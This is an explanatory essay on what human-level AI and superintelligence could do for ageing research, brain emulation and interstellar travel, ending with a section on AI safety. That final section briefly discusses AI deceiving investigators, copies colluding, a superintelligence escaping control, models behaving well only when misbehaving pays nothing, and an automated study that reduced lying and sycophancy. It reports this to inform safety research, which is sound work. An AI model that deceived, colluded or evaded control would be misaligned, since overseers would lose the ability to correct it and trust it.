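Without good biomarkers of ageing, researchers have to wait for people in a trial to become ill or die. A trial needs about 630 deaths to have an 80% chance of detecting a treatment that cuts the death rate by 20%. A trial of 3,000 people aged about 70 would have about 60 deaths a year, so it would take more than ten years. A trial of 30,000 would take just over one year if the treatment worked at once. A treatment that slowly prevented damage would take longer to show a benefit, however many people took part.

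Ageing clocks could give an earlier answer. These formulas estimate a person's biological age from markers such as proteins in the blood or chemical marks on DNA. Biological age measures how well the body's cells and tissues are holding up, as Scientific American explains. Some of the markers, however, don't help explain why people age.

Insilico tried six clocks on blood from 42 of the patients in its rentosertib trial. According to The Next Web, the researchers measured 2,841 proteins and compared them with profiles of 55,319 people in UK Biobank, a large British health study. All six clocks gave a younger biological age for treated patients than for those on placebo. The effect was largest in patients who took 30 mg twice a day. After four weeks, clocks trained to estimate people's age in years put them 2.7 to 3.5 years younger than expected.

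The Nobel laureate Michael Levitt found the agreement between the clocks convincing because they used different proteins and different training data, which makes an error in any one clock less likely. But all six used blood from the same patients, whose disease changes proteins linked to inflammation. As the researchers acknowledge, a drug that helped the patients' lungs could make the patients look younger without slowing ageing anywhere else. It would also be odd for a drug to undo three years of ageing in four weeks and then have a smaller effect at twelve weeks.

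JST's *Four-month oral administration of PAI-1 inhibitor* (2026) reports that relatively healthy older people took a drug called TM5614 for four months, and that their biological age fell by two to three years on average. This trial avoids the problem of lung disease, so it tests more directly whether a drug can change a clock, but it still doesn't show that anyone will live longer.

Before a trial could measure a clock instead of deaths, researchers would have to show that when a treatment lowers biological age, it also lowers the risk of death. It isn't enough for the clock to predict who will die. High levels of "good" cholesterol predict less heart disease, but a drug that raised them by 72% in a trial of 15,000 people increased deaths by more than half, and Pfizer abandoned it in 2006. The trial supports regulators' current practice of not approving medicines based on a change in a protein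 clock.

So validating a clock requires some of the long trials it is meant to replace. Once validated, though, it would speed up every later therapy. If a good clock cut the seven years of trials to two, a therapy that now takes 12 years would take seven at human speed and 2.5 with an AI that thought ten times as fast. An infinitely fast AI would still need two years, only six months less. Better measurement would therefore make human-level AI much more useful, but would not add much to the need for superintelligence.

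### Claude's disputed discovery

AI may already be making ideas less scarce in biology. In September, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) described early results from the company's new biology laboratory. Scientists there had asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to search a large DNA database for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA.

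According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 copies of Claude worked for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 enzymes and narrowed them down to 20. One copy noticed a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria. It wrote a report, and human scientists then tested the finding. Anthropic says this kind of search would take an experienced scientist weeks to months. The copies finished sooner by doing far more work, almost 20,000 hours between them.

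Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had just completed a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said it was essentially his own unpublished finding. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude. Mestre says he can't show that Anthropic took the work. He thinks that either information about it reached the model in training or, more plausibly, people guided the search more than the company's account suggests.

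If Mestre's first explanation is right, Claude had help from the answer. If the second is right, the discovery is better evidence of what human experts can do with AI than of what AI can do alone. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, pointed out that four of the six authors were senior experts, and said AI is good at "grunt work when orchestrated by experts". Alternatively, both groups may have found the same thing independently.

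Nobody yet knows what the enzyme system does, and the work has not been peer reviewed. As with CRISPR's repeats, an unexplained pattern is at best the start of a discovery. Anthropic's scientists now have to do slow laboratory work to understand it. Yuval Elani of Imperial College London thinks robots are still far from managing the fiddly, one-off tasks that a good student does almost instinctively. If he is right, a million AI biologists would soon have more ideas than people could test.

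### Whole brain emulation

Emulation would avoid most of this biology because it doesn't need a healthy body, but someone would first have to scan the brain in enough detail to record its connections. With present methods, this means preserving the brain, cutting it into extremely thin slices and photographing them with an electron microscope, so the original doesn't survive. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. Finally, programmers would have to turn the resulting map of connections into a model that behaves like the brain.

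The largest complete brain maps so far are of fruit flies. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a map of an adult female's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and about 50 million connections. A 2025 map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord includes about 166,000 neurons. Researchers have also mapped small pieces of larger brains. The MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain in 2025, with more than 500 million connections, and another group mapped a similar volume of human brain in 2024.

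A human brain has 86 billion neurons, about 600,000 times as many as the female fly's, and a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres. Imaging the human sample took almost a year and produced 1.4 million gigabytes of data. At that rate, imaging a whole brain would take a million microscopes more than a year and produce 1.7 trillion gigabytes. Better microscopes would reduce the time, but imaging each person's brain would still need an enormous amount of equipment.

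Many copies of a human-level AI could do much of the remaining work. Correcting the fly brain map took roughly 33 person-years. If the effort grows in proportion to the number of neurons, correcting a human brain map would take about 20 million person-years. A million copies working at ten times human speed could finish in two years, and better tracing software would leave them far fewer errors to correct.

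Modelling the brain is harder to achieve through more labour alone, because a map of connections leaves out a lot of what neurons do. Scientists have had a map of the worm *C. elegans*, with its 302 neurons, since 1986, and still can't reproduce all its behaviour from the map. When researchers at Princeton stimulated single neurons in living worms, the other neurons' responses often didn't match what the map suggested. One reason is that neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they aren't connected to.

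Nobody knows how much of this detail an emulation would need. In a 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that running a human brain in real time would take about 10¹⁸ calculations per second with simple models of neurons, or about 10²⁵ if the emulation also had to follow the chemistry inside each cell. The largest scientific supercomputers can do the first but are millions of times too slow for the second. A superintelligence might work out which details to leave out, but human-level researchers might also do this by testing different models of a fly's brain.

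Emulation research at least gets feedback much faster than ageing research, because nobody has to wait for anyone to grow old. Researchers could compare a model of a fly with a living fly the same day, then move on to mice. Uploading seems to require mainly equipment, measurements and a huge amount of work, though one scientific question, about which details of the brain matter, is still unsolved. Batin and colleagues nevertheless place uploading in the era of superintelligence.

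### Whether a copy would be survival

Even a perfect emulation might not save the person. People who think it would usually believe that a person survives as long as their memories, character and ways of thinking continue. On this view the material doesn't matter, since the body already replaces many of its molecules throughout life. In a common thought experiment, surgeons replace one neuron at a time with an artificial one that does exactly the same job. The patient notices nothing, and there is no obvious moment at which they die. If gradual replacement preserves a person, it is hard to explain why replacing everything at once would kill them.

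The main argument against surviving as an emulation is based on a scan that does no damage, so that the original person gets up afterwards and meets the emulation. They are clearly two individuals, and the original wouldn't accept being killed just because the copy would live on. It seems strange that destroying the original during the scan would make the copy the same person. Two emulations from one scan raise a similar problem, because they can't both be the original if they are different people. The philosopher Derek Parfit concluded from such cases that identity isn't what matters, and that the existence of a future person with one's memories and character could be about as good as ordinary survival.

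Software may also be incapable of consciousness, in which case an emulation would not preserve the person, however convincingly it behaved.

In a 2020 survey of philosophers by Bourget and Chalmers, 54% of those who answered considered mind uploading a form of death and 27% considered it survival. More intelligence might produce better arguments, but no obvious experiment could settle the question. Asking the emulation wouldn't help, because it would remember being the original and would say so whether or not the original person had survived.

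The uncertainty matters less to a dying person with no other treatment, who has little to lose by being scanned after death. A healthy person who expected rejuvenation within their lifetime would have good reason to wait for it.

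## What interstellar travel requires

Some requirements of interstellar travel follow from well-tested physics, whereas nobody yet knows what it would take to end ageing. Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, is 4.24 light-years away, so a spacecraft travelling at a fifth of the speed of light would take about 21 years to reach it. Even a superintelligence could not shorten the trip at that speed, or reduce the kinetic energy of a spacecraft of a given mass.

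### Energy, fuel and time

A mass m moving at speed v has a kinetic energy of (γ − 1)mc², where c is the speed of light and γ is 1/√(1 − v²/c²). For one kilogram at a fifth of light speed, this is about 1.9 × 10¹⁵ joules, which a one-gigawatt power station would take three weeks to produce. For a 5,000-tonne ship at a twentieth of light speed, it is about 5.6 × 10²⁰ joules, roughly what the world uses in a year. That ship would take 85 years to reach Proxima Centauri. Neither energy figure includes the energy lost during launch or the energy needed to stop.

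Rockets also have to carry their own fuel, and they burn most of it to accelerate the rest. At speeds well below the speed of light, a rocket's launch mass is its final mass times e^(Δv/u), where Δv is the total change in speed and u is the exhaust speed. A good chemical rocket has an exhaust speed of about 4.5 kilometres per second. To reach a twentieth of the speed of light, its launch mass would have to be more than 10^1,400 times its final mass, which is far more matter than the observable universe contains.

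Nuclear and antimatter rockets would have much faster exhausts. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) estimated that the exhaust could reach about 4% of light speed with nuclear fission, 8% with fusion and 57% with antimatter. We can use these figures to calculate how many tonnes a rocket must weigh at launch for every tonne that arrives, if it accelerates to cruising speed and later brakes to a stop.

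| Type of rocket | Cruising at a twentieth of light speed | Cruising at a fifth of light speed |
|---|---|---|
| Fission | 12 tonnes | 27,000 tonnes |
| Fusion | 3.3 tonnes | 120 tonnes |
| Antimatter | 1.2 tonnes | 2 tonnes |

These numbers assume nearly perfect engines. If a fusion engine had only half the exhaust speed, the 120 tonnes would become about 15,000, because halving the exhaust speed squares the ratio of the ship's fueled mass to its empty mass. A fusion ship that has to stop could therefore plausibly travel at a twentieth of light speed, but is unlikely to reach a fifth.

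### Laser sails

A laser sail avoids the fuel problem because the laser that pushes it stays at home. Light pushes slightly on anything that reflects it, so a powerful enough laser can accelerate a thin mirror to a very high speed. Williams (2026), in *Interstellar Travel IV*, counts sails as the most plausible way to reach another star within a human lifetime. But even a perfect mirror would turn only about 18% of the laser light's energy into motion while accelerating to a fifth of light speed, so each kilogram would take about 10¹⁶ joules of light.

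Breakthrough Starshot, the best-known proposal, would therefore use spacecraft that weigh a few grams. As Benford explains in *Starshot Is a Success (Part II)* (2026), a mothership would release sails about five metres wide and less than a thousandth of a millimetre thick, with instruments built into them. The combined 100-gigawatt beam from 100 million small lasers on the ground would push each sail for ten minutes. About 20 years later, the sail would fly past its target and send back 100 kilobytes of data, about the size of one small photograph.

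The physics is well understood, but the engineering is far from ready. Benford puts the laser array about five orders of magnitude beyond present technology in size and power. Researchers have combined tens of lasers in the laboratory, according to Scientific American's *How a Billionaire's Plan to Reach Another Star Fell Apart*. The full array would also have to correct for atmospheric turbulence with millions of adjustments every second.

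The lasers are also much too expensive. Kelvin Long, a physicist who worked on Starshot, told Scientific American that the cost has to fall from $100 per watt to between one and five cents per watt. At $100 per watt, a 100-gigawatt array would cost $10 trillion. Benford thinks a 100- to 1,000-fold drop would be enough, and hopes that self-driving cars and other products will create a mass market for cheap lasers.

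The sail must absorb almost none of the light that hits it, because absorbed light heats it. *Скорость света на 20%* (2026), a Russian news report, describes a prototype that engineers at three American universities made from molybdenum disulphide and aluminium oxide. It weighs less than a gram per square metre, reflects more than half the light and absorbs less than 4%. Absorption close to 4% would still be far too high. At 4%, a five-metre sail would absorb four gigawatts from the full beam, and to radiate that much heat it would have to reach about 6,200 °C, hotter than the surface of the Sun. The engineers plan to work on heat resistance next.

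Nobody could steer the sail from the ground during the launch, so its shape or surface has to keep it centred on the beam. Experimenters have kept cones five centimetres wide centred on a microwave beam this way. After the flyby, the sail has to aim a weak signal at a target that looks as small as a coin three kilometres away. Benford says researchers have solved most of these problems on paper and now need experiments.

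One of those solutions is to fly more slowly. For a system of a given cost, speed is roughly proportional to 1/m^(1/4), where m is the mass of the spacecraft. Halving the speed therefore allows 16 times the mass, which leaves room for a much better transmitter. The trip would take 42 years instead of 21, which might not matter to people who no longer aged.

### Fusion, antimatter and braking

A Starshot sail can't stop, so it suits only a flyby. A fusion rocket could carry far more and brake at its destination. In 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California released more energy from a pellet of fusion fuel than its lasers had delivered to the pellet. However, the lasers drew about a hundred times as much energy from the grid as the fusion released, and the facility fires only about once a day. Project Daedalus, a design study that the British Interplanetary Society published in 1978,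 called for an engine that would ignite 250 pellets per second for almost four years. Its fuel included some 30,000 tonnes of helium-3, which is so rare on Earth that the designers proposed collecting it from Jupiter's atmosphere. None of this obviously requires new science, but it would take an enormous amount of engineering.

Antimatter is the best fuel in theory, because it turns completely into energy when it meets ordinary matter. A rocket would need about half a tonne of antimatter to stop one tonne cruising at a fifth of light speed. Physicists have made less than about 20 billionths of a gram in total. Making half a tonne would take about 9 × 10¹⁹ joules even if no energy were wasted, and present methods waste almost all of it. The antimatter would then have to spend decades in a magnetic trap without touching the walls. Of the three options, antimatter is the most likely to need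 new science.

Some ways of braking need little or no fuel. A magnetic sail is a large loop of superconducting wire whose magnetic field deflects charged particles in space, which slows the ship. In an interview with Muehlhauser (2014), *Anders Sandberg on Space Colonization*, Sandberg cited a calculation that a magnetic sail could slow a probe from 99% of light speed to ordinary planetary speeds in about two centuries.

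Dust is a danger at any of these speeds. At a fifth of light speed, a grain as wide as a human hair hits with about 800 kilojoules of energy, which Armstrong and Sandberg compare to a grenade blast. Sandberg told Muehlhauser that nobody has measured how common the larger grains are. Designers could add a shield, or send several probes and accept losing some. A thin sail might suffer less damage than a thick hull, since small grains could pass straight through it.

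### What happened to Starshot

The billionaire Yuri Milner announced Starshot in 2016 and pledged $100 million. Its executive director, Pete Worden, has since told Scientific American that the programme is on hold and that he is trying to pass parts of it to others. In *Starshot Is a Success (Part I)*, Benford (2026) says the organisers paused it in 2024 to restructure and look for wider support, and objects to reports that they cancelled it. He led the sail team for several years, so he isn't neutral, but he concedes that the solutions are only at "TRL 2", the second of nine levels of technological readiness, where engineers have a concept but no experimental proof. The final report remains unpublished.

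Insiders disagree about how much Milner spent. Philip Lubin, the physicist whose plan inspired Starshot, counts about $4.5 million across some 30 contracts. Benford calls this absurdly low for eight years of work and estimates $25 million. Even the higher figure is a quarter of the pledge. Scientific American also reports that the 100 Year Starship programme, the Tau Zero Foundation and Project Icarus have achieved little.

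Smaller experiments continue. Universe Today's *Cornell Lightsail Experiment Paves the Way for Interstellar Missions* describes two folded sails that Cornell University engineers released from the International Space Station and opened in orbit. The sails carried chip-sized spacecraft, which sent complete data packets to the ground. The experiments tested unfolding a sail and communicating with such a small spacecraft, but not pushing a sail with a laser.

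Lubin told Scientific American that reaching another star would probably take a large, committed workforce 30 to 50 years. Copies of a human-level AI could do much of that work, such as comparing sail materials in simulations, designing cheaper lasers and running the factories that make them. Starshot's history suggests that funding and manufacturing are delaying the flyby more than a lack of ingenuity is. A 100-gigawatt laser would also be a formidable weapon, so other countries would have to trust whoever controlled it, and greater skill in physics couldn't secure that trust.

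### Why probes need autonomy

A flyby probe traveling at a fifth of light speed would cover the distance between the Earth and the Moon in about six seconds. It could not wait even a minute for instructions, and a reply from Earth would take years. Its software would have to find the planet, aim the camera and correct any fault without help, which is a demanding but narrow task.

Hein and Baxter argue that most interstellar missions don't need general AI, because narrow AI could in principle do each required task. They make an exception for missions with a very wide range of tasks. Besides the Explorer, Philosopher and Founder, they describe the Ambassador, a probe that could contact an alien civilisation.

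| Probe | Tasks it adds | AI it probably needs |
|---|---|---|
| Explorer | Planned observations, repairs | Narrow AI |
| Philosopher | Forming and testing hypotheses | Very capable narrow AI |
| Founder | Finding resources, designing and building habitats | General AI, at or above human level for whole colonies |
| Ambassador | Translation, conversation, diplomacy | General AI with good social judgement |

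To compare the probes, Hein and Baxter add up an AI's expected success at every goal in every environment, giving more weight to the more likely goals and environments. A Founder scores at least as high as a Philosopher because it has to do nearly everything a Philosopher does and more. The formula ranks the probes but doesn't show where human level falls on the scale. For the Founder, Hein and Baxter argue more practically that a colony is so complex that unexpected problems will arise, and a mistake could kill everyone in it.

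The ranking also leaves out how much time each probe has. A Philosopher in orbit around another star could spend fifty years on one hypothesis, and a Founder could build a small habitat and test it for decades before anyone arrived. Human-level AI would be much more useful on such missions than on a mission that allowed only one attempt.

Hein and Baxter think any alien AI would probably be far more advanced than ours, and they use a theorem from logic to argue that a weaker system can't prove that a stronger one is safe. A superintelligent Ambassador would face the same difficulty if it met something more intelligent still, so the possibility of meeting aliens isn't a clear reason to send one.

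### The weight of the onboard computer

Hein and Baxter also estimated how much a computer equal to a human brain would weigh. They assumed the brain does the equivalent of 10²⁰ calculations per second. A supercomputer of the time managed 2.5 × 10¹⁰ per second for each kilogram, and they expected this to improve 100,000-fold by 2050. The computer would then weigh 40 tonnes. It would also need 100 tonnes of solar cells to power it, 100 tonnes of radiators to get rid of the heat, and 20 tonnes of other equipment, for a total of 260 tonnes. They expected the weight to fall to dozens of tonnes by 2060 and perhaps a kilogram by 2090.

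Hardware has improved faster than this for AI, but not for every kind of calculation. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of AI chips announced in 2024, weighs about 1.36 tonnes, uses about 120 kilowatts and does roughly 3.6 × 10¹⁷ low-precision calculations per second. About 280 racks would reach 10²⁰ calculations per second. They would weigh 380 tonnes, almost ten times the estimate for 2050, but use only a third of the estimated 100 megawatts. At the high precision used to rate supercomputers, the same speed would take about 47,000 tonnes of racks. AI models work well at low precision, but nobody knows what precision a brain emulation would need.

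The assumption of 10²⁰ calculations per second has held up less well. A language model needs about two calculations per active parameter for each word or part of a word it writes. A model with a trillion active parameters that wrote 100 words a second would therefore need about 2 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second, or two millionths of the brain estimate. Today's models aren't at human level in everything, but they already do a lot of skilled work without simulating a brain. A human-level AI might therefore need only a few tonnes of hardware. However, its chips would have to survive decades of cosmic rays, and Hein and Baxter note that spacecraft computers lag about a hundredfold behind those on the ground.

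The computer's weight is a smaller obstacle than it seemed in 2018, at least for large probes. A Starshot sail still couldn't carry the computer, but it wouldn't need to.

### Eternity in six hours

Armstrong and Sandberg wanted to know why we see no sign of aliens. To show how puzzling this is, they worked out how a civilisation like ours could send self-replicating probes to every galaxy within reach. Their plan has five steps:

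1. Machines build one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury and use the power to mine the planet.
2. Other machines launch the metal into orbit around the Sun and make it into mirrors and generators, which beam back power for more mining.
3. After 31 years Mercury is gone, and a swarm of collectors surrounds the Sun.
4. Electromagnetic launchers fire the probes, which carry fuel only for braking.
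5. Each probe lands on an asteroid or planet, builds copies of itself and starts again.

Collectors could surround the Sun in 31 years because their total area would grow exponentially. On the paper's assumptions, one square kilometre of collectors near Mercury provides enough power to lift the material for about 136 more square kilometres in a year. Turning that material into working collectors takes five years. So the total area can grow several hundred times over in each five-year cycle, and about six cycles are enough.

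In the fusion version, the civilisation launches about 1.5 billion probes at 80% of light speed, two for each galaxy. Each weighs 15 tonnes, almost all of it rocket, and delivers a 30-gram replicator. Together the probes carry 1.4 × 10³⁰ joules of kinetic energy. If the collectors turn a third of the Sun's light into usable power and the launchers waste half of that, collecting enough energy for the launches takes six hours, which gives the paper its title. It would take 11,400 years if the replicators weighed 500 tonnes, the upper limit that Armstrong and Sandberg take from a detailed 1980 design.

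A probe to a nearby star would need far less energy. The launcher would have to accelerate about 1,800 tonnes to send a 500-tonne replicator at a twentieth of light speed with a fission rocket for braking. That takes 2 × 10²⁰ joules, a third of what the world now uses in a year. The swarm of collectors would supply that much in about three microseconds, so reaching Proxima Centauri would not require dismantling Mercury to build one.

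The plan assumes that people will eventually be able to do anything that happens in nature, including self-replication and intelligence, and that any task that can be performed can be automated. Armstrong and Sandberg expect people to achieve self-replication and AI within the next few millennia, a much weaker claim than the 31 years might suggest.

Neither assumption includes superintelligence. The 1980 replicator needs only basic AI, and Sandberg told Muehlhauser that "even lower order intelligence might be adequate" for the mining and construction. He pointed out that animals build elaborate structures without much general intelligence. Human-level AI could also design and supervise the machines, though it would have to avoid errors that spread from copy to copy. Automation can supply the large amount of energy and the many machines required.

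The computer may be the hardest part of the probe to copy. A modern chip factory depends on thousands of suppliers and extremely pure materials, and a probe would have to rebuild all of that from rock and ice. Hein and Baxter note that most robots that copy themselves today only assemble parts made by people. They suggest starting with partial replication. For example, a probe could bring a hundred sets of chips, make everything else on arrival, and build a hundred copies of itself, which is still plenty for exploring nearby stars.

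The 30-gram replicator is much more doubtful. Armstrong and Sandberg compare it to an acorn, which weighs about a gram and grows into a tree that makes more acorns. But an acorn depends on air, rain and soil that other organisms have prepared, and it doesn't have to build a launcher. The comparison shows that a very small object can start a large process, but not that people or human-level AI could ever design such an object to work on an asteroid.

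### Crewed ships

Carrying people makes a ship heavier. *Artificial Intelligence Probes for Interstellar Exploration and Colonization* (Hein, 2016) uses a rough figure of 100 tonnes of ship per person, so the 5,000-tonne ship could carry 50 people. Each person needs about five kilograms of food, water and oxygen a day. Over 85 years, that comes to almost 7,800 tonnes for the crew, more than the mass of the whole ship. If the crew recycled 98% of it, they would need only about 155 tonnes of supplies. The International Space Station already recovers about 98% of its water, but its crew gets nearly all its food from Earth.

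Closed ecosystems have a poor record. In 1991 eight people sealed themselves into Biosphere 2, a large glasshouse in Arizona with its own farm and miniature rainforest. Soil microbes used up oxygen faster than the plants replaced it. After 16 months the level had fallen from 21% to about 14%, and the managers had to pump more in. A starship crew would have no such outside help. Human-level AI could monitor such a system and design better ones, but somebody would still have to run one for decades to see what goes wrong.

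Radiation is at least as serious a problem. On its way to Mars, the Curiosity rover measured about 1.8 millisieverts a day inside its spacecraft, mostly from cosmic rays. At that rate, a crew member would reach NASA's career limit of 600 millisieverts within a year, and almost a hundred times that limit by the end of an 85-year voyage. Good shielding takes several tonnes per square metre. A spherical cabin 20 metres across has a surface area of about 1,260 square metres, so shielding it at five tonnes per square metre would take 6,300 tonnes. The shield alone would be heavier than the ship in the example, which suggests that 100 tonnes per person is too low.

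Laser sails might carry people too. Benford reports that the engineer Kevin Parkin has designed crewed sails more than 100 metres wide. Parkin notes that energy production has doubled about every 40 years since 1800, and expects there to be enough for the simplest crewed missions by 2100. But accelerating one 100-tonne ship to half the speed of light would take about 3.3 × 10²¹ joules of laser light. If Parkin's trend continues, that is about as much energy as the whole world would produce in a year and a half at the 2100 rate. The ship could carry one person and would need a separate way to brake.

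### Passengers who don't age

Ending ageing would change these calculations more than most improvements to the engine. If the crew faced the constant risk of death that Bostrom takes from healthy 20-to-25-year-olds, about 94% would survive an 85-year voyage, so they wouldn't have to raise and train replacements on the way. They could also travel more slowly, at one hundredth of light speed. The trip would then take 424 years and about three quarters of the crew would survive it, but each kilogram would need only a twenty-fifth of the energy required for the 85-year voyage.

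On the longer trip, supplies for 50 people would grow from 155 tonnes to almost 800, even with 98% recycling, and everything on board would have to work for four centuries. The crew would also absorb five times as much radiation. Medicine that could repair the damage of ageing might also repair some of the radiation damage, but the ship would need to carry the equipment for it. Accidents would probably be more common on a starship than among young people on Earth, so 94% is optimistic.

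Emulated passengers would need no food or air, and they could be switched off for the trip. Hein includes a probe that carries brain emulations among his basic types, but he estimates that in 2050 running one emulation would take a 260-tonne probe, more than twice what he allows for a living person. Storing emulations would take much less mass than running them. Armstrong and Sandberg put the connections of a human brain at 100 terabytes, so DNA could in principle store a thousand people in about a milligram. One computer could then run them in turns until machines at the destination had built more computers.

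Once a probe had built a receiver and enough computers, later passengers could travel by radio. Sending 100 terabytes at a gigabit per second takes about nine days, and the signal would take 4.24 years to reach Proxima Centauri. This would be by far the fastest and cheapest way to travel for anyone who accepts the copy that arrives as themselves.

Embryos would be another light cargo, but AI would have to raise the children without human adults. Hein and Baxter doubt that androids with good language skills would be enough, because we don't fully understand what children get from other people. Human-level AI might still be a bad parent, and testing it would mean experimenting on children.

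### What human-level AI could achieve

A flyby is well within reach of human-level AI, and might not need it. The onboard software can be narrow, the physics is known, and the remaining work is mainly experiments and manufacturing. Human-level AI would help most by making lasers cheaper and the world richer. A launch in the second half of this century seems plausible if someone pays for it, and the first data could arrive about 25 years later.

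A probe that stops and copies itself is harder to build, but human-level AI could plausibly build that too. The main doubts are about how to brake, whether with fusion engines or another method, and how to make chips far from Earth. Engineers could work on both problems within the solar system, for example by building a partly self-copying factory on the Moon or an asteroid. Progress after arrival could be slow, since the 1980 design takes 500 years to make each copy.

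Crewed travel is the least certain of the three goals, mostly because a ship must be so massive and keep people alive for so long. It doesn't clearly require any idea that a human-level mind couldn't have. But a society would need far more energy than the world has now, reliable closed habitats, and decades of tests before it could responsibly send anyone. Human-level AI could provide the labour for all of this. If it also ended ageing, the people who paid for the ship could live long enough to travel on it.

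### What superintelligence might add

Launching 500-tonne replicators to the other galaxies would take 11,400 years of the Sun's energy output, while launching 30-gram replicators would take six hours of it. Physics may allow both designs. If only a superintelligence could design the smaller one, then expanding across the universe would take millions of times less energy with superintelligence than without it, even though superintelligence isn't needed to reach the nearest stars.

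Superintelligence might also replace some of the tests. Engineers can try an engine on the ground, but they can't easily find out what 85 years in space will do to a ship without waiting 85 years. A system that could predict the effects from first principles would save a lot of time and perhaps many lives. As with ageing, nobody knows how far reasoning could replace testing.

Superintelligence could be even more valuable at the destination. A crew or a Founder probe that met something unexpected could not get advice from Earth for eight and a half years, and the advice might be based on old information. Terraforming, or changing a whole planet so people can live on it, may be too complicated for human-level minds to do safely. Settlers could avoid the problem by living in artificial habitats.

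Finally, superintelligence might discover new physics that leads to a better way to make antimatter or a source of energy nobody has thought of. Faster-than-light travel would contradict relativity as we understand it, so hoping for it is not a strong reason to build superintelligence.

Waiting for a better starship can mean arriving sooner. A ship that left now at a twentieth of light speed would reach Proxima Centauri in 2111. If human-level AI spent the next 40 years developing a ship that could travel at a fifth of light speed, that ship would arrive 24 years earlier, in 2087.

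## What a slower path does for safety

Researchers could use the decades in which engineers might develop a faster starship to make AI safer. On the slower path, people would work with human-level AI for some years before building superintelligence, or would never build it. Whether this lowers the total risk depends on how much people can learn from human-level systems and on what else goes wrong in the meantime.

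### How time at human level could help

People can follow the reasoning of a human-level AI, but checking its behaviour takes time. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation of one serious case of misbehaviour could take weeks or months. Investigators have to find out whether the AI deceived anyone, whether copies of it worked together, and which part of its training was responsible. If a company replaces its best model every few months, the findings may describe a model it no longer uses.

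People are also more likely to be able to recover from mistakes. An AI with roughly human skill at planning and deception can do serious damage, but people have long experience of stopping other people. They can switch the system off, work out what went wrong and try again. A superintelligence that escaped control might not leave anyone able to try again. Human-level AI loses some of this advantage as the number of copies grows.

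Human-level AI would also let researchers test alignment methods on a real system before they had to rely on them for a stronger one. A method that works on a chatbot may fail on an AI that works alone for a month, and researchers can only find out by trying it on one. But a system too weak to overpower people may behave well only because it would gain nothing by behaving badly, so a method could pass every test at human level and still fail on a stronger system.

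The copies could do some of this research themselves. If 1% of the ten million researcher-years in the earlier example went to alignment, the field would get 100,000 researcher-years every year, far more than it gets now.

Finally, governments and companies would have time to adapt. They still lack some basic rules. For example, an OpenAI spokesperson says in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* that AI developers have no clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour.

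NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei thinks a slower pace is worthwhile only if companies use it to strengthen their safeguards. He wants them to work on alignment, testing, day-to-day operations such as monitoring, and interpretability, which means finding out what happens inside a model. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety and related work when it delayed training its next flagship model by at least six weeks.

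### Bostrom's phases of safety research

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once the system that researchers are worried about exists, and then to slow down again. The table shows the phases he expects.

| Phase | How long it lasts | Safety progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Until AGI is technically ready | Moderate |
| 2a | Weeks to months | Very rapid |
| 2b | About a year | Fast |
| 2c | Several years | About as fast as in phase 1 |
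| 2d | Indefinitely | Very slow |

In phase 1, researchers can study only weaker systems and have to guess which methods will carry over. Once the real system exists, they can run it in a closed environment, look for failures while slowly raising its abilities, and use it to help with the research. Safety research therefore advances quickly at first, which Bostrom calls a "safety windfall". It then slows because researchers solve the easier problems first.

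These reasons are sensible, but they aren't measurements, and nobody has been through phase 2 yet. They support the order of the phases much better than how long each one should last.

The phases also fit a stop at human level only partly. Bostrom's "real system" is the one that somebody will eventually launch, and he doesn't separate human-level AI from superintelligence. If researchers study human-level AI and developers later launch something far stronger, much of the windfall will have come from studying the wrong system. Some of the lessons would carry over, but researchers would have to learn the rest from the superintelligence, when experiments are much more dangerous.

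Bostrom also considers tests that show how risky a system is. In his model, researchers run a new test each time they have cut the risk by another 20%, and a system's chance of failing a test equals its risk of causing a catastrophe at that point. A system that started at 95% risk would have only a 5% chance of passing the first three tests, compared with 66% for one that started at 20% and 82% for one that started at 10%. A few tests would therefore usually expose a very risky system, but they would hardly distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. The tests help only if the people in charge are willing to delay a launch when a system fails.

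### AI as an alignment researcher

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether AI can do part of this work. They gave copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 ten known faults of language models to fix, including lying under pressure, agreeing with users who are wrong, and obeying disguised harmful requests.

For each fault, five copies worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small model with two to seven billion parameters. A copy read the literature, proposed a training method, and trained the model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks, and the copy posted its score and code for the others to build on. The overall score was the geometric mean of the share of possible improvement achieved on each benchmark, which is lower than the ordinary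 average when results are uneven. A method that achieved 64% on two benchmarks but 1% on a third would score 16%, while the ordinary average would be 43%.

The copies found methods that reduced all ten faults. The best methods also improved results on a benchmark the copies had never seen, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They usually worked even when another AI invented new conversations to provoke the fault.

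Chen and colleagues compared the results with ideas from 28 human safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the ten faults. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. For deception, Anthropic reports that the AI researchers achieved 85% of the possible improvement and the humans 20%. The comparison is unfair to the humans because they couldn't see their results and try again. The AI's score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, and picking the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates how good a method is. Cost may matter more than the difference in scores. A copy of the AI cost about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150, so the same money buys 37 times as many hours of AI work.

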